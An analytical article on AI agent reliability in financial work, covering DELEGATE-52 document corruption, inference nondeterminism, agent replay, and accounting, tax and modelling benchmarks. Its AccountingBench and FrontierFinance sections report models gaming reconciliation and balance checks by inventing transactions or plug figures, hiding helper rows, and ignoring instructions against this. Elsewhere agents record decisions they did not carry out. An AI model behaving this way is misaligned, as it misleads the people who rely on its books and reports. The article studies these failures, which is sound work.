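Real documents are closer to bookkeeping than letters or word lists are. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark with documents from 52 fields of work. The model makes an edit and is then told to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original document, so a program can measure the damage without a reference answer for each edit.

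One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one edit, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and in the reverse edit it merges them in date order. Other edits convert the amounts to euros or rewrite the ledger in the format of Beancount, an accounting program.

Each run consists of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The model starts every edit in a new session. It receives the current files and some unneeded documents on the same topic, but no record of its earlier work. Errors can therefore pass from one edit to the next only through the edited files, much as a wrong closing balance carries over into the next month's accounts.

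For each field, a program breaks the document into its parts and compares their content with the original. In a recipe, for example, it accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g but marks down a change to 800 g. The scores below are averages over all fields. The "constant loss" column shows what the scores would be if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Content kept after one round trip | After ten, at constant loss | After ten, measured | Runs with a sudden large loss |
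|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 44% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 1% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed most of the difference between them.

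Results also varied greatly by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Laban and colleagues name earnings statements as an example of a field where models do worse. They publish results for individual fields, including accounting, only as colour-coded score bands, but they give an average for the group of structured records that includes accounting. GPT-5.2 kept 91.5% of the content in that group after a single round trip, compared with 97.3% in science and engineering.

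In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 kept a smaller share of the content when it edited longer documents. The experiment used ledgers, spreadsheets and three other kinds of document made up of many entries, each in several lengths. After 20 edits, the model had kept 91.4% of the content of documents with about 1,000 tokens, 79.0% at 4,000 tokens and 59.9% at 10,000. The gap between the shortest and longest documents had been only seven percentage points after the first two edits. A company's ledger for a year could be much longer than 10,000 tokens, so asking a model to rewrite the whole file is risky even if it did well on a short sample.

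### Why the losses slow down

Every model in the table kept more content than constant loss would predict. One reason is that each document has only five to ten different edits, so most runs repeat some of them. Most of the new damage seems to come from new kinds of edits. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single edit ten times, it kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied.

Differences between documents can also make the average loss slow down, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall. Suppose three quarters of the documents are never damaged and the rest lose 12.8% of their remaining content on each round trip. The average content remaining is then 96.8% after one round trip and 81% after ten, very close to the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though every damaged document decays at a constant rate. We therefore can't tell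 from the benchmark's average whether any particular ledger is becoming safer to edit.

The losses continued after 20 edits. In a test with 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after the first 20 to 58.7% at the end.

### Content kept is not a success rate

A score of 80.9% is the average share of content kept, not the share of documents that survived intact. With 100 ledgers of 200 entries each, the average would be 99.5% if every ledger had one wrong entry, and also if one ledger lost half its entries and the other 99 were perfect. No ledger is fully correct in the first case, but 99% are in the second. The compounding formula needs the share of runs without any error, which can't be calculated from this average.

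DELEGATE-52 looks more like the second case, because most of the damage comes in large, sudden losses. The last column of the table shows the share of runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, such drops made up about 86% of all losses. Since 38% of its runs had at least one, at most 62% can have avoided damage, well below its average score of 80.9%. Even the 98% readiness threshold is loose by accounting standards, since it would allow four wrong entries in a ledger of 200.

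The scores may also be somewhat too high. A model can carry out only part of an edit, which makes the edit easier to reverse. GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, classified about one in six of the sampled edits as only partly done. The program also can compare only the original with the final version, so a poor edit that is easy to undo may still get a high score.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletions explained only about a quarter of the loss. In bookkeeping, alterations are harder to detect than deletions. A company can detect missing entries by counting them, but to detect a changed amount it would also need to compare totals, and even that wouldn't reveal a payment moved to the wrong expense category.

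Asking another model to find the damage was not a good substitute for fixed comparison rules. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well documents had kept their meaning. When the edited document was about as long as the original, GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the program's scores. Models tended to rate damaged documents highly because the documents still looked similar to the originals.

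### Why tools did not help

In the main test, the model had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with a basic harness that let them read and write files and run Python code. All four did worse with these tools, which should have reduced the damage because a program that moves ledger lines from one file to another can't change a digit in them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1, the weakest, fell from 49.5% to 40.4%.

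Changing files with code would have protected the content, but GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its changes and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For most of the other changes, the models wrote the new file contents themselves, so they still had to copy every amount token by token. Using tools also meant reading two to five times as much text, and long contexts tend to make models less accurate.

The choice of tasks also affected the results, because the benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Its tasks require judgment, such as deciding what each expense was for when splitting a ledger by category. A better harness could have the model assign a category to each line number and have a program move the lines. The model could still choose the wrong category, but it could no longer change an amount. Laban and colleagues did not test this design, and they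 describe their harness as basic.

Microsoft made the same point after the paper attracted attention. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, it describes the benchmark as a stress test and warns against treating the simple harness as typical of commercial products. It says systems in real use can reduce the damage with verification loops, which check each result before continuing, and with tools built for a particular field. Microsoft also reports an average loss of under 1% in Python work, compared with 19% to 34% for strong models across all fields.

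This is a reasonable limit on what the benchmark can prove, but Microsoft gives no measurements from systems with such safeguards. Its reply also attributes the protection to the software around the model, which supports the view that the model alone doesn't provide it.

### Results for newer models

All these results come from models that are at least some months old. The newest model in the running-total results is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the counting study dates from May 2026. Scores have risen quickly. On DELEGATE-52, GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. Current models would probably do better, but no DELEGATE-52 results for late-2026 models appear to have been published.

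The closest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test, a benchmark of business tasks from the analyst firm Signal65. *Correct work, measured* (Shrout, 2026) describes the benchmark, which gives 44 model configurations the same tasks and grades the results with code. In September 2026, Signal65 reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had completed 276 of 280 items in the agentic part, a failure rate of 1.4%. The result suggests that current agents complete many business tasks reliably, but it doesn't show how their accuracy changes as a task gets longer.

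Three experiments would fill most of the gap. Repeating the edited-record test on current thinking models would show whether they still make more mistakes after earlier mistakes. Running DELEGATE-52 on ledgers alone and counting the runs that end with every entry correct would give a success rate a finance department could use. Running it again with a program that moves the entries and checks the totals would show how much of the remaining damage ordinary software can prevent.

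## Whether the same input produces the same action

A finance team that runs an agent twice on the same invoice expects the same payment both times. Repeatability helps auditors reconstruct decisions and engineers find faults. But language models often produce different outputs from the same input, even when the request turns off random sampling. The variation starts with rounding differences in the server's arithmetic, which can lead to a different answer or series of tool calls.

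### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token as the next one instead of drawing at random. The same input can still produce different outputs because the scores can vary.

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. One common format, bfloat16, keeps only two to three decimal digits. Because of the rounding, a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

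- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in September 2025 that the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users in batches. In a large batch, each processor core can work out a whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and then add up the parts. Suppose the sum is 1,000 + 4 + 4 and each result is rounded to three significant digits. One core adding from left to right would get 1,000. If one core held the 1,000 while another added the two fours, the total would be 1,010.

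Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which many engineers had blamed for inconsistent outputs, plays no part when a model generates text. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same outputs, but customers control only their own requests, so the output looks random to them.

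These differences are tiny and usually don't change the output, because one token is much more probable than the others. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and that choice affects every later token. For example, a payment agent might be almost equally likely to request the exchange rate for the invoice date or the payment date. The number of other customers using the server could then determine which rate the company pays.

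Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A change in server load can change a model's final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero and varied only how many problems the server handled at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Qwen's overall score moved by only about four problems, because the answers that became wrong nearly balanced those that became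 right. A company that tracks only its agent's error rate could miss this, because the agent would get about the same number of invoices wrong in each run, but not the same invoices.

Besides load, the number and type of GPUs also affect outputs, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports. The effect is strongest in models that reason before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. Customers of hosted models see the combined effect of these causes. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* tested five hosted models with settings that should have made their outputs repeatable, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs.

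An agent has more chances to diverge than a single model response does, because each tool result goes back into the prompt for the next call. If a payment took seven model calls and each had a 95% chance of repeating exactly, the whole run would repeat only about 70% of the time.

### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up many numbers, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. A job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 55 seconds with the first version of the rewrite and 42 seconds (62% longer than the standard) with an improved one.

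SGLang and another widely used program for running open-weight models soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that it slowed SGLang by an average of 34%, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server could produce.

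The slowdown from repeatable calculation is now shrinking. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the built-in repeatable modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as normal service, while Detent took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps most of the fast methods of calculation but stops the software from switching between them according to the batch. *DeepSeek-V4 (2026)*, the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant calculation throughout training and use, and reports negligible overhead in text generation.

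As of late 2026, companies that run their own models with vLLM or SGLang can turn on a mode meant to produce the same output from the same input. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still calls the feature a beta and lists the hardware and models it supports. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that is off by default and can also use a seed to repeat outputs above temperature zero. However, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

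The modes also work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores a model computes for the next token when the server handles the same text in different ways, such as in one piece or in several. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every test, and SGLang's did so with one of its two methods for a central calculation. With Gemma 3 4B, both modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM doesn't list Gemma 3 among its tested models, and a different score doesn't always mean a different token. Still, a company should test its own model before relying on the setting. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a machine-checked proof of repeatability. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it ran more slowly than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

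Customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider promises. DeepSeek's report describes the company's calculations but makes no commitment to customers. Cohere's seed has the limits described earlier. *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a team that spent three days looking for a fault in its tests before finding a footnote in the provider's documentation: "seed provides best-effort determinism."

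Even with a perfect batch-invariant mode, Detent's outputs match only when the model, hardware set-up and settings are the same. If an auditor asked about a payment two years later, the company would need to have kept all three to reproduce the output.

### A test on financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured repeatability in financial work by running five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs in total. The table shows the share of outputs at temperature zero that were identical character for character.

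| Model | Questions about reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the architecture of large models makes them unsuitable for regulated work, and they recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their data don't support so broad a claim. Only one model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, had more than 100 billion parameters, and it is on vLLM's list of models tested successfully in batch-invariant mode. Its low score is therefore probably due more to how the provider ran it than to the model itself. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, which gives small differences more text over which to grow.

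Even with a perfect score of 16 identical outputs out of 16, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 81%. The study also measured whether outputs repeated, but did not establish that they were correct. Its check on database queries accepted totals within 5% of the correct figure, which would allow an error of up to $659 on the $13,184.92 payment to Weber Pumpen.

### Replaying whole runs

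An agent can reach the same decision by different routes, so comparing only its final answers may hide a skipped check. The Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) is a set of tools for replaying financial agents and comparing their records. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses it to compare decisions, sets of tools and sequences of tools. A fourth level, which also covers arguments and results, needs fuller records:

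| What must match | A difference that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | One run checked the supplier's bank details and another did not |
| The set of tools called | One run checked the details before paying and another afterwards |
| The sequence of tools | One run looked up the wrong supplier with the right tool |
| The sequence with arguments and results | Every record left out the same call |

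The current version of the study covers 2,957 runs in 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one task. In the compliance task, the agent reads an alert about a transaction and decides whether to dismiss it, investigate it or escalate it to a person. In the data-operations task, the agent fixes, escalates or quarantines a faulty financial record. All the cases are invented, and the tools are simulated.

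The largest contrast came from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on the data-operations task. It made the same decision in all three trials for 84% of the 50 cases, but used the same sequence of tools in all three for only 26%. In at least 29 cases, therefore, the agent repeated its decision but varied its sequence of tools.

In one worked example, an agent was given a record with a negative trade price. It could look up the details of the fault, compare the price with reference data, search for earlier fixes, test a repair or apply one. The recorded decision was "quarantine", which seems sensible for an impossible price, but "quarantine" was also the default label that the program filled in when it could not find a decision in an agent's answer. The stored results don't show which decisions came from the agent, so some of the agreement in the data-operations results may come from the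 default label.

The configurations are also hard to compare with one another. Models reached through a provider's service had three trials per case, and models on a local machine had eight. The study counts a case as repeatable only if all its trials agree, which becomes harder with more trials. Suppose an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. The chance that k trials all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three trials and 43% for eight. The same agent would look much less repeatable in the longer test. (This measure asks only for agreement, whereas pass^k, used in some benchmarks, asks for k correct runs.)

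The older records contain the names of the tools but not their arguments, so two runs could look identical even if they looked up different customers. The Claude requests left out the temperature setting, although the logs recorded it as zero, so Claude Sonnet 4's 26% may reflect random sampling as well as the server effects.

Khatchadourian's claims have become narrower over time. An earlier version of *Replayable Financial Agents*, which covered 74 configurations, reported that small models were 100% repeatable and that repeatable models also tended to base their answers more closely on evidence, with a correlation of 0.45. The March 2026 version replaced simulated experiments with measured ones and found no detectable correlation between repeatability and accuracy. The current version drops the pooled correlation, a portfolio task with inconsistent totals and labels, and some stress-test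 figures that were projections. Khatchadourian also explains that the "faithfulness score" in the original logs recorded only whether the decision matched the label assigned to the case, and did not measure the use of evidence. The study now presents replay as a way to find cases worth inspecting and makes no claim about which models are safe to deploy.

### Same tools, different arguments

Newer models show the same pattern. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 compliance and data-operations cases in July 2026. This time the records included arguments and results, and runs with unreadable decisions no longer received a default label. The requests used the provider's default sampling settings, as a company using these models normally would.

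| Average agreement | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Sequence of tool names | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 84% and 26% above. DFAH-Bench scores each case by the share of runs that match the most common result, so two matching runs out of three count as 67%, whereas the older measure would count the case as a failure. The new measure also depends much less on the number of trials. The agent that gives the same answer 90% of the time would score about 91% on average with three trials and 90% with eight.

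Some of the variation is harmless, such as a differently worded reason for escalating a case, but some of it changes the evidence the agent finds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in the first run it searched the history of earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 similar cases. The missing history didn't change the decision here, but it might in another case.

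An agent can also make the same decision in every run but act on it differently. In the older records, Qwen 2.5 7B decided "auto-fix" in all eight runs of one case but applied the fix in only seven. In the eighth, it tested the fix and stopped. Gemini 2.0 Flash decided "escalate" in all three runs of another case but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. For a payment agent, the equivalent would be reporting an invoice as paid without sending the payment. Comparing only the final answers would miss this, so a company also needs to compare the calls that could move money.

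That comparison works only if the record is complete. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the record of each of 48 runs. Agreement stayed at 100% because every record had lost the same information. Comparing the records with a second log, which the software wrote as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

### Repeating a wrong answer

Qin and colleagues define repeatable output without requiring it to be correct, and some of the repeatable output in the experiments was clearly wrong. In a reconciliation test in DFAH-Bench, the rule required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Granite 4.1 3B, a small open-weight model, was given a difference of 2,000 cents and chose "investigate" in all three runs. It got a perfect score for repeatability because it also used the same tools with the same arguments each time.

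The same can happen when a model decides whether another model's action may go ahead. Khatchadourian tested two such systems on 108 banking situations with known correct verdicts, running each situation three times. The more repeatable system's verdicts matched across runs 98.7% of the time but were correct only 54.5% of the time. It gave the wrong verdict all three times in 46 situations. The other system's verdicts matched 93.1% of the time and were correct 82.6% of the time.

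Repeatability can make a safeguard ineffective. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running a model several times on important decisions and proceeding only if the outputs agree. This check may catch a misread invoice if the model misreads it on only some runs. A fully repeatable model would misread it the same way each time, so the outputs would agree and the check would miss the error.

Determinism also makes errors easier to find in testing. If an agent gets a particular invoice wrong in 1% of runs, engineers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, but one run is enough if it gets the invoice wrong every time. They can then change the prompt or a tool and rerun the invoice, knowing that any difference comes from their change rather than from server load.

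A rerun is less useful to an auditor, because the data the agent uses can also change. The exchange-rate service may return a corrected rate, or someone may have updated the supplier's bank details. To explain a past payment, the company needs the original calls, arguments and results, which ordinary software can store when the payment happens, whether or not the model would produce the same output again.

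## Benchmarks of accounting, tax and financial modelling

Finance benchmarks test agents on work that companies might delegate to them, such as closing a month's books or preparing a tax return. The best scores range from about 11% on professional tax assignments to 84% on short accounting tasks, partly because some benchmarks fail a task for one wrong figure while others only deduct points. Most benchmarks start every task from correct data, so they measure average accuracy. A benchmark can measure error accumulation only if the agent has to continue from its own earlier work.

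### Closing the books month after month

AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose released in July 2025, had models keep the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Each month, the model had to record the transactions, assign them to the right accounts and reconcile the ledger with outside records such as bank statements. It then started the next month from the ledger it had produced. Penrose compared the balances with those of a certified accountant.

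*The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

The final gap doesn't by itself prove that the models got worse at the work, because an error of 1% a month, always in the same direction, would compound to about 13% in a year. Penrose's team gave better evidence of a decline in a Hacker News discussion, which the site Frontpage reproduces. They said that Claude and Grok 4 performed about as well as accountants for the first few months, then got worse as more data came in.

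The errors passed from month to month through the ledger, much as they did through the edited files in DELEGATE-52. A growing context was not the main cause, because Penrose cleared the context every month and let the model look up its past decisions through tool calls. In one example, an account's opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models could still fetch the records but could not make sense of them. They tended to leave the problem alone or make a first pass without removing duplicate entries, and the next month began with worse balances.

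Penrose had included a check that should have exposed such problems. The model had to explain any difference between an account's balance in the ledger and on the bank statement. If the ledger shows $48,500 and the bank shows $50,000, a $1,500 payment that the bank has not yet processed would explain the gap, but so would an invented one. Models passed the check by making up transactions or pulling in unrelated ones. "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference," one agent wrote in its log. Penrose added instructions against this, which helped at first, but the models eventually ignored them.

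The check applied a fixed rule, but the model supplied some of the data that the rule tested. The software could have caught an invented payment only by matching each entry to a record that the model could not change. Bank reconciliation also can't detect an entry in the wrong category. For example, Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription when it belonged under the cost of sales. This overstated the company's gross profit but left its bank balance correct.

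Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted only the run with the best final accuracy, so the published curves probably overstate the models' accuracy. It also deliberately used a loose harness and expected a stricter one to produce better results. No later AccountingBench results appear to have been published, so the scores describe models from mid-2025.

### Separate accounting tasks

DualEntry, which sells accounting software, runs a newer benchmark of 101 separate tasks, ranging from classifying transactions to reconciling bank accounts and closing a month's books. Fixed rules grade each answer, with no partial credit. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (Abaza, 2026) reported results for 42 models in August 2026. Grok 4.5 came first with 84.2%, or about 85 of the 101 tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, were only about one task behind,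 so the order at the top means little.

Accuracy varies widely between kinds of work, which the overall score doesn't show. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on both transaction classification and journal entries but only 50% on month-end close. Eight independent steps at 92% accuracy would all succeed 51% of the time, so compounding errors alone could produce a gap of that size. The month-end close tasks may also contain harder steps.

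Scores from different editions of DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% in an earlier edition and 80.2% in the August edition. The model was the same, so the settings, tasks or marking probably changed.

DualEntry's interpretation also suits its business. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, co-founder Santiago Nestares warns that errors can quickly cascade through financial reports without "system-level controls and validation". He may well be right, but the benchmark doesn't test his claim, because it measures the models without such controls. Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question* raises the same objection to several finance benchmarks.

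Digits, another accounting software vendor, did measure the effect of adding a system around the model. The best general-purpose model scored 81% in its basic form and 87% with added instructions and tools, which removed about a third of the errors. The enhanced set-ups ran 5 to 22 times slower. Digits reports 97.8% for its own product. In an earlier Digits study, described by Public Accountant, one safeguard blocked any category missing from the client's chart of accounts, the list of accounts its ledger uses. Software can easily enforce this rule, but the model can still choose the wrong account from the list.

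APEX-Accounting, released in July 2026, gives agents longer tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, had more than 40 accounting professionals write them (Mercor, 2026). Each task is set at the end of a month in a fictional company with its own accounts, records and accounting software. The benchmark therefore tests how an agent handles several connected steps, but not whether errors in one month lead to worse errors in the next.

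Agents sometimes lost track of their own findings. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* explains that a model might find a discrepancy early, then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. Reasoning was the main cause of 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Better search tools would not fix those failures, because the agent already had the information.

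An LLM judge marks each APEX task against an average of 13.7 criteria, and Mercor reports that the judge agrees with expert graders 97% of the time. If that figure applies to each criterion and the judge's errors are independent, about a third of tasks would contain at least one wrong mark. These errors would have little effect on an average score, but would matter much more if a task failed on any missed criterion.

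Fixed code can check some accounting work more directly. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* summarises FinBalance, a benchmark in which models turn source documents into journal entries and then into a balance sheet. A program replays the entries to calculate the balance sheet they actually produce. The models' balance sheets often differed considerably from the calculated ones, so a company should calculate its reports from the ledger instead of accepting a model's totals.

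### Building a financial model

A financial model is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's results or estimates its value. Its cells depend on one another, so one wrong assumption can change the whole result. Suppose a business will generate $100 million in cash next year, growing by 2% a year forever. The standard formula divides that cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A discount rate of 8% gives a value of $1.67 billion and 9% gives $1.43 billion, so an error of one percentage point in the discount rate changes the valuation by about $240 million.

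Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, gave agents 25 tasks of this kind. The agents had to find the company's filings, choose assumptions and build the spreadsheet from scratch. Finance professionals also did ten of the tasks themselves, and experts marked their work alongside that of the two strongest agents:

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
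| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human expert on three of the ten tasks. Both agents were good at extracting and explaining information from filings, but they struggled to keep track of how figures depended on one another. They linked forecasts to the wrong periods and combined unrelated amounts in one formula. Neither could correctly build circular calculations, such as when interest depends on debt and debt depends on the cash left after interest.

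The agents also often typed fixed values where the spreadsheet needed formulas, even though formulas were available and would have given them exact, deterministic calculation. If a cell contains the number 1,667 instead of the valuation formula, it won't update when the discount rate changes, and a reviewer can't trace where the number came from. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with some labels in white text, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function.

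As in AccountingBench, models passed checks without solving the underlying problem. They often inserted implausible, invented figures to make a balance sheet balance. A check that assets equal liabilities plus equity is necessary, but any model that can write to the sheet can pass it by adding the missing amount.

The marking gives partial credit and deducts more for mistakes that would take a person longer to fix, so one wrong line doesn't normally fail a task. But a spreadsheet fails outright if it uses the wrong financial year or contains no working formulas.

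Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a model could grade the agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently gave higher scores than the experts did, even with detailed grading instructions. The instructions raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62. This is a reason for caution about any finance benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, especially if nobody has compared the judge's scores with those of experts.

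The agents in *FrontierFinance* had only a simple harness, and both models have successors. But agents still fail most tasks on a newer benchmark, MBABench 2.0, which is listed in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. It has 101 expert-written tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them in the Codex harness, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7.9% in Claude Code.

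### Tax and spreadsheet work in late 2026

A tax return is a good test of how errors spread because most of its lines depend on earlier ones. micro1's tax benchmark, *Realm*, describes the work as a chain of calculations that carries values from form to form. A wrong income figure can change a deduction, a credit and the final tax. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* notes that this makes it hard to trace an error in a finished return to its source.

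*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information they needed to calculate US federal income tax. Even on a simplified set of cases, the best models got fewer than a third of returns right in July 2025. Accounting Today later put the best score in the mid-30% range. These scores use a strict standard in which a single wrong line makes the whole return wrong.

Models often misused the tax tables, an error that a calculator alone would not prevent. People with taxable incomes below $100,000 generally have to look up their tax in an official table, which gives one amount for each $50 band of income. For a single person with $40,049 in taxable income in 2024, applying the tax rates directly gives exactly $4,573.88, but the correct entry on the form is the table's figure of $4,571. Conventional tax software avoids the error because a programmer has written the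 lookup rule into it.

Results on professional tax work are available for models from late 2026. Surge AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, publishes rankings for three relevant benchmarks in its *Benchmarks*. DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments on subjects such as partnerships, estates and international tax, with a total of 1,789 files. Agents must also notice issues that the client has overlooked. DAYJOB: Finance covers areas such as banking, credit and investing, and GDP.xlsx contains questions about professional spreadsheets.

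| Model | DAYJOB: Tax | DAYJOB: Finance | GDP.xlsx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | 40.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 36.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | 37.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% | 30.5% | 38.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score on DAYJOB: Tax, and Gemini 4 Argon has the highest on GDP.xlsx. A company therefore can't choose a model for tax work by its spreadsheet score, or the reverse. DAYJOB: Tax has only 50 assignments, so the differences between the top three models are too small to rank them reliably.

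To pass a tax assignment, an agent must earn at least 95% of the points in the marking scheme. If a scheme had 20 equally weighted points, an agent could miss one and still pass, but would fail if it missed two. An agent that earned each point 82% of the time would pass only about 10% of such assignments. A low pass rate can therefore come from work that is mostly right, although a client would still need someone to find the mistakes. Surge's ranking gives no pass mark for GDP.xlsx or DAYJOB: Finance, so their percentages may not mean the same thing as the tax pass rate.

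Scores are improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.5% on DAYJOB: Finance, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 40.5%. On GDP.xlsx, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%.

The choice of tasks can affect scores more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts at the tax assignments but completed nearly every item in Signal65's test of business tasks. Tax questions are also much easier for models than tax assignments. Vals AI no longer runs *TaxEval*, its question-answering test, on new models because scores have levelled off, with the best at about 80%.

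### Succeeding on every attempt

An average score doesn't show whether an agent can do the same task correctly again. The τ-bench family of benchmarks measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all k independent attempts. If the chance of success is p each time, pass^k is p^k. An agent that pays a supplier correctly 95% of the time has an 81% chance of getting four payments right (0.95^4) and a 54% chance of getting a year of monthly payments right (0.95^12).

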